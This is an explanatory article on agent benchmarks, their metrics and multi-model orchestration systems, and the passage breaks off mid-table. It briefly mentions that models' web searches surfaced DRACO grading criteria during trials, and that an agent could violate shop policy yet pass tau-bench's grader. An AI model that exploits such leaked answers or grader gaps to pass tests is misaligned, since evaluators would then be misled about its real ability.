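# How AI agents are evaluated on benchmarks, and whether the gains carry over to real work

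## Agents, harnesses, benchmarks and how scores are counted

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that works on a task over many steps, using tools and responding to the results. A coding agent, for instance, opens a file, changes a line, runs the program, reads the error message and changes the line again. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them, and the usual score is the share of tasks a system completes. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents' scores influence what companies claim about their products and where research money goes.

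Earlier benchmarks for language models were mostly written exams. A well-known one, GPQA Diamond, has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, with four options each, so guessing earns about 25%. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the set includes only questions that two experts both answered correctly and that most skilled non-experts got wrong. The model answers each question with a letter, and a script compares the letter with the answer key.

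In an agentic benchmark, the agent makes changes in a real computer environment or a mock company database. The grader (the tests, rules, model or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded) usually checks the state in which the agent left it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which may write that it has booked the flight but succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. Mistakes also carry forward. An agent that misreads a file at step five may base the next thirty steps on the misreading, whereas a wrong answer in an exam affects only one question.

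### One repair task from start to finish

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built SWE-bench, the model for most software-repair benchmarks, from the public history of open-source projects. On GitHub, a website where many programmers keep their code, users report faults or request features in "issues", and contributors answer with "pull requests", which are proposed changes to the code. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular projects in the Python programming language. They kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and dropped any that made no failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

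One of them, sphinx-8713, comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. The task's files are the text of the issue, a copy of the Sphinx code from before the repair, the tests, and the human contributor's repair, known as the gold patch. The issue is that Sphinx incorrectly formats a section headed "Other Parameters" when a user turns on the `napoleon_use_param` setting. The person who reported it pointed to the suspect code and included examples that reproduce the error.

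A language model only produces text, so it cannot open any of these files by itself. It needs a harness (also called a scaffold), the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules. *SWE-agent* (2024) describes a harness for this kind of work, with a file viewer, a file editor, a search system and a component that manages how much text the model has in view. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) uses the same harness and lists the actions available to the model, which include running a command, viewing a file, replacing one exact piece of text with another, and submitting its work.

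A run is one attempt by one system at one task, and it works as a loop. The harness sends the model the issue and the list of tools. The model replies with an action, the harness carries it out inside a sealed copy of the project and returns the output, and the model chooses its next action. On the Sphinx task, an agent would probably search for "Other Parameters", open the file that handles it, write a short script that reproduces the fault, edit the code and run the script again. The loop stops when the model submits or reaches a limit, such as 50 turns. The harness keeps a trace, the full record of messages, tool calls and results. The grader receives a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add.

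Jimenez and colleagues describe a simpler attempt, because in 2023 they tested models without a loop. They gave SWE-Llama, a model they had trained for such repairs, the issue and the full contents of the files that the gold patch edits. The input was 1,558 lines long, and the model wrote its patch in one go. It edited the correct function in the correct file, but its patch behaved as if the setting were always on, while the gold patch checks the setting first.

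The grader applied the patch and ran the tests. One test generates documentation with the setting off and compares the text with what Sphinx should produce. The texts differed, so the test failed, and because SWE-bench gives no partial credit, the whole attempt failed too. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains that a patch must pass every test that the repair should turn from failing to passing, and every test that passed before and should still pass, so a patch that repairs the reported fault but breaks something else scores the same as no patch.

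Other agentic benchmarks have much the same parts. Buchanan and colleagues describe a task as a timed exam made up of an instruction, an environment, a known-correct solution, a test that runs after the agent stops, and limits on time, memory and processors. The known-correct solution proves that the task is solvable and that the test accepts at least one right answer, but the test may still reject other right answers.

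### Three families of benchmarks

SWE-Bench Pro is Scale AI's harder successor to SWE-bench. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and 731 of the tasks are public. The average gold patch changes 107 lines across four files, compared with 33 lines and fewer than two files in the original. The agent gets a rewritten issue, a list of requirements and, where the tests depend on them, the names of the functions it must create. One task is to make Open Library, a book catalogue, fall back on Google Books when Amazon has no record of a title. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but OpenAI also judged about 30% of the tasks broken and withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

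In Terminal-Bench, the agent gets a command line and a technical job to complete, and a test script checks the result. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists compiling code, training models and configuring systems among the jobs. The current version, 4.0, dates from August 2026, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*. It has 66 tasks, and the Terminal-Bench team gives the agent up to eight hours for each.

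The tau-bench family, from the customer-service company Sierra, tests agents on help-desk work. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a second language model plays the customer, and the agent has a policy document and tools for reading and changing the company's records. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair, but will take whichever option saves more money if the shop allows only one. The grader checks that the final database matches the single correct outcome and that the agent told the customer the right amounts. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also gives the simulated customer tools, such as a switch for airplane mode on a mock phone, so the agent has to talk the customer through a repair. Sierra's third version, released in March 2026, added voice calls and tasks that require searching internal company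 documents. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) built the document tasks around a mock bank.

These tests go out of date quickly. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, now lists GPQA Diamond and two of the tau-bench sets as legacy evaluations on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, while Terminal-Bench 4.0 counts toward its main index.

### What a published score belongs to

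A score on an agentic benchmark measures a model and its harness together, as Anthropic points out, though news reports tend to attach it to the model alone. Leaderboards name both. Terminal-Bench 3.0, for example, lists 34.4% for "GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex)" and 33.8% for "Fable 5 (Claude Code)", with the harness in parentheses. The choice of harness can matter a good deal. When Buchanan and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 under the standard time limit, it scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in a plain reference harness.

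Scores also depend on the budget. Deng and colleagues report results for the same models on the same 731 public tasks, once with a limit of 50 turns and once with a $2 cost limit as well. With only the turn limit, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and GPT-5, at its high setting, solved 41.8%. With the cost limit added, Sonnet 4 fell to 17.6% and GPT-5 to 25.9%. GPT-5's lead in the second test may only reflect that it was cheaper to run, rather than better at programming. For this reason, some leaderboards fix the budget. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that official entries for Terminal-Bench 2.0 had to make five attempts at each task and could not change the time or hardware limits.

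The grader can also be wrong, either failing a good solution or passing a bad one. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline policy of a τ²-bench task and got the customer a better result than the task's designers had foreseen, but the grader marked this as a failure. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the shop's policy by processing a return without first asking the customer to confirm it, and still pass because the database ends up correct.

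An honest description of a score includes at least the model, the harness, the budget, the grader and the version of the task set. The Terminal-Bench team uses its version numbers to show whether old results need a fresh run. They do if the first number changes, because the tasks or the agent's limits have changed. A change in the second number means that only the grading has changed, so developers can regrade their old attempts.

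### Counting successes: pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. If the agent solves a given task with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, meaning that each starts from a fresh environment with no memory of the others, its performance can be summarized by three common measures. The table lists them, with their values for p = 0.6 and k = 3 in the last column.

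| Measure | Chance that… | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | one run succeeds | p | 0.6 |
| pass@k | at least one of k runs succeeds | 1 − (1 − p)^k | 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936 |
| pass^k | all k runs succeed | p^k | 0.6³ = 0.216 |

The same agent therefore looks nearly perfect or quite unreliable, depending on the measure. Pass@1 suits someone who gives the agent a job once and uses whatever it returns. Pass@k suits work in which one good attempt is enough and an easy, reliable check can find it, as when a programmer already has tests that will reject bad patches. It is of little use for work without such a check, because someone still has to pick the good attempt out of the three. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which is 0.216 for this agent, for jobs such as customer service, where a company needs the agent to handle the same request correctly every time.

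Evaluators don't know p in advance, so they estimate pass^k and pass@k from repeated runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs on a task, Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k as C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The estimate for pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). With six successes in ten runs, there are 120 possible groups of three runs. All three runs succeeded in 20 of these groups and all three failed in 4, so the estimates are 0.167 for pass^3 and 0.967 for pass@3. Cubing the observed success rate of 0.6 would give 0.216 for pass^3, which is an overestimate on average.

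The benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over all its tasks. Each task's estimate has to be calculated before averaging, because agents with the same average pass@1 can have different pass@k and pass^k scores. An agent with a pass@1 of 60% might have a 60% chance on every task. Or it might solve 60% of the tasks every time and the rest never, in which case pass@3 and pass^3 are also 60%. Real agents fall somewhere in between. In the retail tasks of the original tau-bench, GPT-4o had a pass^1 of about 61% and a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been about 2%. Much of its success must therefore have come from tasks it solved almost every time, which pass^1 alone doesn't show.

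### Several models in one system

The gap between 0.6 and 0.936 is also one reason to build a system that combines several attempts or several models. Such a system needs an orchestrator, a program or model that decides which models work on a task, what instructions they get, and how to combine their outputs. The models it calls are its workers, and the set it may call is its pool. From outside, the system looks like a single agent. It returns one answer per task, so the benchmark records a pass@1 score, however many attempts went into the answer. If the orchestrator makes three attempts with p = 0.6 and returns one of them unchanged, it can reach 0.936 only if it always recognizes a successful attempt. Since mid-2026, several companies, including the Japanese firm Sakana AI with its system Fugu, have reported that combined systems match or beat the best single model on agentic benchmarks.

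Can a combined system match the best single model? What can we conclude from its score after accounting for cost, test conditions and chance? If the gain on the benchmark is real, how much of it carries over to the work people want done?

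## How several models are combined into one system

Most combined systems use one of five designs, or a mixture of them. A router sends each task to one model. A cascade runs a cheap model first, then a stronger one if the result fails a check. In a critique system, a second model reviews the first model's draft. A panel answers the same request several times in parallel, and a synthesizer merges the answers. A planner breaks the task into steps and assigns them to worker models. Routers and cascades return one model's work unchanged, so they can succeed only on tasks that some model in the pool solves. The other designs produce new work, which can be better or worse than any single model's output.

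### Routers

A router reads the request before any model works on it and chooses one model. That model does the whole task, and its answer is the system's answer. Routing adds almost nothing to the cost, and it can save a lot when many requests are easy.

Garg, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026), in *HyDRA*, describe the router behind the chat window of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. A small language model reads the user's latest message and gives it four scores between 0 and 1, for how much reasoning, code writing, debugging and tool use it calls for. A settings file holds four matching scores for each model in the pool, based mainly on public benchmarks. The router then works out each model's shortfall:

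shortfall(m) = Σ w_k × max(0, r_k − c_mk)

Here r_k is what the request needs on dimension k, c_mk is model m's score on it, and w_k is a weight. Suppose a request needs 0.6 for reasoning, 0.5 for debugging and nothing else. A model with scores of 0.4 and 0.7 has a shortfall of 0.2 times the reasoning weight, because its spare debugging ability does not make up for its weaker reasoning. The router picks the cheapest model whose shortfall is within a threshold, which operators can raise to save money or lower to protect quality.

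Garg and colleagues tested it with a pool of five models on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench. The best single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved 371 tasks (74.2%). At its best setting, the router solved 377 (75.4%) and cost 12.9% less than Sonnet. At a cheaper setting, it solved 74.0% and cost 54.1% less. Neither solve rate differed significantly from Sonnet's, so the clear gain was the lower cost. At least one model in the pool solved each of 431 tasks, 60 more than Sonnet alone, so the router achieved a net gain of six tasks out of a possible 60.

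Routers go wrong mainly because it is hard to tell from a request how difficult the work will be. "Why does this test fail?" might need a one-line change or a week of work. When Garg and colleagues examined the router's 50 most damaging choices, they attributed 40% to ambiguous requests and 35% to hidden complexity. Changing models later is also expensive, because model providers charge about 90% less for text that the same model has already processed, and a switch in mid-conversation loses that discount. The Copilot router therefore chooses a model at the first message, and again only after the software has summarized the conversation.

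A trained router can also stop distinguishing between requests. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* describes a 2026 test in which three routers sent nearly every request to the smallest model in the pool. That was the right choice for 79.3% of the test requests, so the routers looked fairly accurate, but removing the information they were supposed to use made no difference. They scored 78.7% on a task set where perfect choices would have scored 86.6%.

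### What it takes to beat the best model

Suppose that model A solves 70 of 100 tasks and model B solves 65. Both solve 58 of them, which leaves 12 that only A solves, 7 that only B solves and 23 that neither solves. The oracle ceiling, the share of tasks that at least one model solves, is (58 + 12 + 7) / 100 = 77%.

The choice of model matters only on the 19 tasks that just one of A and B solves. If the orchestrator picks the right model on a share q of those, the system solves 58 + 19q tasks. At 80% it solves 73.2, which is 3.2 more than A alone. At 60% it solves 69.4, which is fewer than A alone. The break-even point is 12/19, or about 63%, because always choosing A is right on 12 of the 19. The break-even point is higher when the split is more uneven. If only A solved 17 of the 19 and only B solved 2, the orchestrator would have to be right more than 89% of the time to beat A.

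The room for improvement depends on how often the models fail on different tasks. If A and B failed independently, both would fail on about 0.30 × 0.35 × 100 = 10.5 tasks rather than 23, and the ceiling would be 89.5. Real models tend to fail on the same tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the answers pairs of models give when both are wrong. On one set of questions, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of those cases, although neither company has announced a connection. More accurate models also had more similar errors, which limits the gain from combining the best models available.

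Comparing models in pairs understates how often they all fail on the same problem. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models, and every model failed on 17 of them (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise overlaps predicted fewer than half as many. Some problems seem to be hard for all current models in a way that pairwise comparisons miss. A router, vote or cascade can't solve these problems, however many models it combines.

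### Why oracle figures overstate the gain

The oracle ceiling is easy to calculate once the grader has marked every answer, but an orchestrator has to choose without those marks. The most detailed estimates of what perfect choices would achieve come from *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026). Most of the researchers work at Martian, a company that develops model routers. They ran 21 models on 16 benchmarks, ten times per question, and calculated results for two kinds of oracle. The first picks the model with the highest true chance of success on each question before any model answers. The second chooses after all the answers are in and picks a correct one whenever there is one.

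On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the best single model solved 40.8% of tasks. Choosing the best model for each task in advance would have solved 49.0%. Running every model once and having a perfect judge pick from the results would have solved 57.4%, and running every model ten times with the same judge would have solved 74.2%. Ten runs of every model takes 210 attempts per task and costs $122.89, compared with $2.61 for the best single model.

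According to the study's subtitle, benchmarks "miss 82% of model performance", which is the average cut in the error rate when every model gets ten attempts and a perfect judge picks the answer. The comparison is at matched cost according to the abstract, but in the detailed results this setup costs an average of $9.34 per question, with the judge counted as free, against $0.17 for the best model. Averaging percentage cuts also gives a lot of weight to nearly solved benchmarks. If the best model is always chosen in advance, a rise from 97.4% to 99.5% on one set of short programming exercises counts as an 80% cut in errors, while a rise from 40.8% to 49.0% on Terminal-Bench counts as 14%. Across all 16 benchmarks, choosing this way raises the average score from 82.4% to 88.8%.

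Chance inflates simpler oracle estimates further. If 21 models each have a 50% chance of solving a task, no router can do better than 50% on it. But if each model makes one attempt, at least one will almost certainly succeed, and an evaluator who counts the task as solved when any model solves it will credit a perfect router with about 100%. With ten attempts each, the luckiest model will still show a success rate of about 79% on average. Fowler and colleagues correct for this effect, which was modest in their data, at 4.5 points on the worst-affected benchmark and 0.6 points on average, but would be larger with fewer attempts.

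Lucky guesses also affect the ceiling. On a question with four options, ten models that guess at random have a 94% chance of including at least one right answer. Chen found that at least one of 52 models was right on each of 130 questions from GPQA Diamond, which implies a ceiling of 100%. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions and had models write their own answers, every model failed on 10 of them. Part of the apparent headroom on a multiple-choice test may therefore come from lucky guesses, which no orchestrator could learn to exploit.

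Actual routers close little of the gap between the best single model and an oracle, which picks a correct model whenever the pool contains one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ten routing methods on shared data in *LLMRouterBench*. For a pool of 20 small models, *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) gives average scores of 68.0 for the best single model, 71.9 for the best router and 91.6 for the oracle. Using the best model for each dataset would have scored 73.1, so the routers seem to have learned to tell mathematics from code but not much more. On 410 questions that at most three of the 20 models answered correctly, two of the leading routers picked a correct model about 24% of the time, compared with at most 15% for random choice.

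With a pool of 13 large models, the best router improved on GPT-5 by about 4%, while several others did worse than GPT-5 alone. Chen also used GPT-5-mini as a router, giving it a description of each model's strengths. It sent every question to the same model, which happened to be the best one, so it scored the same as that model alone.

Fowler and colleagues point out that their ceiling could also be too low for agents, because they kept the same model throughout each run. A system that changes models between steps might solve tasks that no single model solves, though this takes more than a router.

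### Cascades

A cascade tries a cheap model first, then checks the result to decide whether to accept it or send the request to a stronger model. If a cheap attempt costs $1 and a strong one $10, a cascade that sends 30% of requests to the strong model costs an average of $4 per request, ignoring the cost of the check. If it sends more than 90%, it costs more than using the strong model every time. The user also waits for two attempts whenever the first one fails the check.

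Chen built a cascade from GPT-5-nano, which answered 74.8% of the test questions correctly, and Claude Opus 4.8, which answered 92.1% correctly. GPT-5-nano answered each question five times, and the cascade sent the question to Opus when the five answers disagreed too much. The cascade scored 12.1 points higher than a system that spent the same amount but chose at random which questions to send to Opus. When Chen added noise to the disagreement check until it was little better than chance, the advantage shrank to 1.2 points.

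The value of a cascade therefore depends almost entirely on its check. If the check accepts bad work, the user gets a wrong answer that the strong model might have avoided. If it rejects good work, the user pays for both models, and the strong one may fail where the cheap one succeeded. Comparing five answers works for questions with short answers, but it is harder to apply to agents, since five correct patches for the same fault may all look different. A coding cascade needs tests it can run or a model that can judge the patch, and a patch that passes the available tests may still fail the grader's.

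### Critique by a second model

In a critique system, one model writes a draft, a second model reads the task and the draft and writes comments, and the first model revises the draft. The second model may notice a requirement that the first one missed. Because the revision is a new answer, the system can solve a task that each model fails on its own.

Review by a second model can also spoil a correct draft. Suppose the first model gets 70 of 100 tasks right. If it repairs 20% of its 30 failures after the review, it gains 6 tasks. If it also breaks 10% of its 70 successes, it loses 7 and ends up at 69. A strong first model has more successes to lose than failures to repair, so its reviewer must rarely flag correct work as wrong.

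Developers often choose a reviewer model from a different company, hoping it will not share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code. The evidence on correlated errors suggests that this helps only partly. A reviewer that cannot run the code is also limited to flagging suspicious lines, because it cannot confirm that the program fails.

### Panels with a synthesizer

A panel sends the whole request to several models at once, and a synthesizer reads their answers and writes a final one. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential early version with three layers. In the first layer, six openly available models answered the request. In the second, the same six models each read all six answers and wrote an improved one. In the third, a single model read the improved answers and wrote the final one. On AlpacaEval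 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 judges replies to 805 everyday instructions, the system scored 65.1%, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o.

Wang and colleagues also tested how much the variety of models mattered, using a smaller version with two layers. It scored 47.8% with one preliminary answer, 56.7% with six answers from the same model, and 61.3% with six answers from six different models. About two thirds of the improvement came from having more answers, and the remaining third came from using different models.

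Later work further weakened the case for variety. According to Chen, *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) found that combining repeated answers from one strong model often works better than mixing models, because weaker models lower the average quality of the answers being combined. In Chen's own tests, simple majority votes among three models scored an average of 10 points below the best of the three on a hard question set. But when the models were about equally good, votes among three different models beat votes among three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points.

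OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many developers' models through one service, brought the panel design to a wider public with a product called Fusion. Each model on the panel can search the web and read pages. A judge model then lists where the answers agree, where they conflict, what only one found and what all missed, and the final model writes its answer from that analysis. Thomas's *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion* reports OpenRouter's own test on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks from the search company Perplexity. The tasks cover ten fields, including law, medicine and finance. A grading model marks each answer against about 39 weighted criteria, some of which subtract points for errors.

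| System | Score | Tasks scored |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 + GPT-5.5 | 69.0% | 93 |
| Opus 4.8 + GPT-5.5 + Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3% | 100 |
| Opus 4.8 + GPT-5.5 | 67.6% | 100 |
| Opus 4.8 + Opus 4.8 | 65.5% | 100 |
| Fable 5 alone | 65.3% | 93 |
| Gemini 3 Flash + Kimi K2.6 + DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 100 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro alone | 60.3% | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 60.0% | 100 |
| Opus 4.8 alone | 58.8% | 100 |

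Opus 4.8 wrote the final answer for every panel. Fable 5's content filters blocked seven of the tasks, so OpenRouter scored Fable 5 and the panel that included it on the other 93, which makes comparisons with the remaining systems uneven. Even if Fable 5 had earned full marks on all seven missing tasks, its average would have been 67.7%, still slightly below the three-model panel's 68.3%. Thomas gives no margins of error, so it is unclear how much of that gap is due to chance.

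The row with two copies of Opus 4.8 is probably the most informative. Combining the model with itself raised its score by 6.7 points, and replacing one copy with GPT-5.5 added another 2.1. As with Mixture-of-Agents, most of the gain came from making more attempts and merging them. Thomas suspects that Opus 4.8 alone would have scored higher if allowed more tool calls. If so, part of the apparent benefit of synthesis may come from more searching, and only a comparison at equal cost could separate the two effects.

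During OpenRouter's first trials, the models' web searches turned up the DRACO grading criteria. OpenRouter blocked the sites that hosted them before producing any of the published scores. It gave every system the same search, page-reading and command-line tools. The panel of three cheap models cost about half as much as Fable 5 and scored 0.6 points lower. A call to Fusion often takes two to three times as long as an ordinary call because the synthesizer has to wait for the slowest panel member. Thomas says that Fusion is not a drop-in replacement for a coding model and that DRACO contains no long-running tasks.

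The academic paper *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller gain on the same 100 tasks. In its system, Grok 4.6 analyzed answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, then wrote a final answer. None of the models could search the web, and the scoring differed from OpenRouter's, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. The combined system scored 70.98 and Opus 5 alone scored 70.52, a difference of 0.46 points (95% interval −0.69 to 1.61). Each scored higher than the other on 49 tasks. Picking the best of the three original answers for each task would have scored 72.35.

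Wu and colleagues found that when all three panel members had met a grading criterion, the final answer met it 99.1% of the time. The figure fell to 85.7% when two had met it and to 51.1% when only one had. The synthesizer therefore dropped about half of the points that only one model had found, and these are the points a panel is supposed to add. In a task about insurance for journalists, it removed a ranking of insurers because it judged the evidence too thin. This lost marks, though it may have been a sensible decision for a real client. The full process produced about three times as much text as Opus 5 alone, counting the intermediate answers.

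Panels suit research reports better than they suit agents that change things. A synthesizer can merge two essays, but two agents editing the same files will interfere with each other, and there may be no sensible way to merge their patches. vLLM's *Beyond One Model* describes an open-source version of Fusion that avoids this problem by giving tools only to the final model. The panel members read the conversation and earlier tool results and offer advice. Operators can choose whether the system stops or continues with fewer answers when a member fails to reply.

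### Planners with workers

A planner directs the task from start to finish. It receives the request and a list of workers and tools, chooses a step, writes instructions for a worker, reads the result and decides what to do next. In a single run, it can assign one model to find a formula, another to write the code and a third to check the output. This design can do more than any router, but it also gives the planner more chances to make mistakes. If its instructions leave out a requirement, the worker will probably miss it, and if the planner accepts a wrong result, later steps will build on that result.

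NVIDIA's *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) showed that a small model could learn to direct much larger ones, including GPT-5. The paper started with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The trained model could also search the web and run code, and it had up to 50 turns per task.

The model was trained by reinforcement learning. It made several attempts at each task, and training shifted it toward the attempts with above-average rewards. Only successful attempts earned a reward, which was larger if they cost less, ran faster and used the tools the user preferred. Su and colleagues also varied the available tools and their prices between tasks, so that the model would learn to use the tool descriptions rather than default to one tool. The training set was small. NVIDIA's *Train Small Orchestration Agents to Solve Big Problems*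 gives a total of 552 synthetic problems and 1,296 prompts.

The resulting model, Orchestrator-8B, scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, while GPT-5 with search and code tools scored 35.1%. On τ²-bench, the customer-service test, Orchestrator-8B scored 80.2% and GPT-5 scored 77.7%. That lead is less certain, because OpenAI had reported 84.2% for GPT-5 and Su and colleagues could not reproduce that figure in their own setup. The orchestrated system's advantage in cost was much larger than its advantage in accuracy. Averaged over Humanity's Last Exam and a fact-finding benchmark called FRAMES, it cost 9.2 cents per question, compared with 30.2 cents for GPT-5.

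Untrained planners delegated poorly in Su and colleagues' comparison. When the researchers gave GPT-5 the same workers and simply instructed it to coordinate them, its score on Humanity's Last Exam fell from 35.1% to 21.2%, because it passed most of the work to the weaker GPT-5-mini instead of doing it itself. Untrained Qwen3-8B relied heavily on GPT-5 and scored 30.6%, at three times the cost of the trained version. Sakana AI's research systems Trinity and the Conductor, and its product Fugu, also use trained orchestrators.

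### Choosing a design for each task

GitHub's HydraFusion, a research preview in Copilot, combines several of these designs. It scores each coding request on the same four abilities as the Copilot router and uses the scores to decide how to handle it. An easy request goes to one model. For other requests, HydraFusion either uses a cascade or has one model write a draft, a model from a different family review it, and the first model revise it once. The reviewing model has no tools and cannot change the code.

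GitHub's *Project HydraFusion* compares the system with Claude Opus 5 on three benchmarks. One, DeepSWE, consists of repairs in large code projects, and another, CheckpointBench, is GitHub's own set of tasks based on real Copilot sessions.

| Benchmark | Quality compared with Opus 5 | Estimated cost compared with Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | +4.9 points | 67% lower |
| DeepSWE | −1.5 points | 36% lower |
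| CheckpointBench | −0.1 points | 65% lower |

All three cost figures are estimates based on assumed prices, although they include every draft, review, retry and switch to a stronger model. HydraFusion roughly matched Opus 5 at a much lower estimated cost, and clearly beat it in quality on one of the three benchmarks. All the models ran at a medium reasoning setting, so the table does not show how Opus 5 would have done with more reasoning. GitHub also used GPT-5.6 Sol as a baseline, but its summary table compares HydraFusion only with Opus 5.

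The quality figures may also be somewhat too high, because GitHub repeatedly adjusted HydraFusion on these same three benchmarks and published the results of the best version. When developers try many versions on the same tasks, the winner's lead usually comes partly from luck or a close fit with those tasks. Testing on new tasks would show how much of the lead remains. GitHub plans to use the preview to find out how the system performs on developers' own work. For now, it recommends trying HydraFusion on substantial tasks that fit in a single prompt.

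## Sakana Fugu: how it was trained and how its scores compare

The best-known claim that a combined system can match the best single model came from Sakana AI. Its June 2026 release announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, put the stronger version of Fugu "shoulder-to-shoulder" with Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, two Anthropic models that Fugu could not call. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) explains how the company trained the system and where it got the comparison scores.

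Fugu came out in two versions, and users see each as a single model. Plain Fugu is a router that picks one worker model for each input. Fugu-Ultra is a planner that writes instructions for several workers and takes longer to answer. In June, the pool of workers included Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, Claude Opus 4.8 from Anthropic and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI.

### How Fugu chooses a worker

Sakana built Fugu on a language model that chooses a worker for each input without having to write anything. As the model reads the input, it computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the text. A small added component, the selection head, turns this list into one score for each worker, and the scores determine which worker gets the input. Choosing this way is fast and takes little computation, because a language model normally needs a separate computation for every word or word fragment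 it writes.

The design comes from Trinity, an earlier Sakana research system. Trinity also gave the chosen model a role. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* product page lists the roles as thinker, worker and verifier. Fugu doesn't assign roles, so it has fewer options to choose from.

In a coding harness, each tool result reaches Fugu as a new input, so it can change workers in the middle of a task. On a Terminal-Bench task to merge two code branches, GPT-5.5 fetched the files and started the merge. When the merge produced a conflict, Fugu switched to Opus 4.8, which found that neither branch contained the right solution and worked one out from scratch. Fowler and colleagues' router ceiling does not cover switching workers within a task.

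Sakana trained Fugu in two stages. The first used single questions with known answers, in coding, mathematics, reasoning and other fields. Every worker answered every question n times, and Sakana averaged the results to get r̄_ij, the average reward of worker j on question i. It then converted these averages into target shares:

p_i(j) = exp(r̄_ij / τ) / Σ_k exp(r̄_ik / τ)

Here p_i(j) is worker j's share for question i, exp is the exponential function, and the sum runs over every worker k in the pool. A lower temperature τ gives the best worker a larger share. Suppose three workers have averages of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. With τ = 0.3, their shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. With τ = 0.1, the best worker gets 95%. Shares carry more information than a label for the best worker alone, because they distinguish a close second from a distant last.

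Training then brought Fugu's own choices closer to the targets by minimizing this quantity:

L(θ) = (1/|D|) Σ_i KL(p_i ‖ π_θ(· | q_i))

θ stands for the parameters that training can change, D for the set of questions, |D| for their number and q_i for question i. π_θ(· | q_i) is the set of probabilities that Fugu gives the workers after reading the question. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far these probabilities are from the targets. It equals Σ_j p_i(j) log(p_i(j) / π_θ(j | q_i)), which is zero when they match exactly.

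Sakana changed very little of the underlying language model. A model's parameters are stored in grids of numbers called matrices, and each matrix can be broken down into a rotation, a stretch along certain directions and another rotation. Sakana adjusted only the selection head and the amounts of stretch in some of the matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has almost 17 million entries but only 4,096 stretch values.

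Success on single questions is a poor predictor of how well a worker will handle a long coding session. Sakana found that some models plan well but are less reliable at editing files and reacting to errors, while others score lower on reasoning tests but perform better inside a harness. The second stage therefore used whole tasks, which Sakana built from sessions in coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex. A run earned 1 if the task succeeded and 0 otherwise.

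A run can involve many choices of worker, and the final result does not reveal which of them mattered. Sakana used an evolutionary search called sep-CMA-ES, which needs only the final result. In each round, the search creates λ slightly different versions of Fugu:

θ^(k) = θ_t + σ_t D_t z^(k), for k = 1, …, λ

θ_t is the current set of parameters, and θ^(k) is the kth variation on it. z^(k) is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, σ_t sets the overall size of the changes, and D_t (a diagonal matrix, unrelated to the question set D) adjusts the size separately for each parameter. Each version attempts the tasks several times, and the search ranks the versions by average success. The next starting point combines the best μ of them:

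θ_(t+1) = θ_t + σ_t D_t Σ_j w_j z_(j:λ), for j = 1, …, μ

z_(j:λ) is the list of random numbers behind the jth-best version, and w_j is the weight it gets, with better versions counting for more. Over many rounds, the parameters drift toward choices that finish more tasks. The method suits Fugu because the first stage had already given it a good starting point and there were few parameters to search over.

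### How Fugu-Ultra writes a workflow

Fugu-Ultra grew out of the Conductor, another Sakana research system. It reads a task and writes a workflow of up to five steps. Each step has an instruction, the number of the worker that will carry it out, and an access list of the earlier steps whose results that worker may see. The output of the last step is the system's answer.

For a question from Humanity's Last Exam about the video game Heroes of Might and Magic III, Fugu-Ultra wrote a workflow with roughly this outline:

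| Step | Worker | Instruction | Access list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Work out the result of the battle | None |
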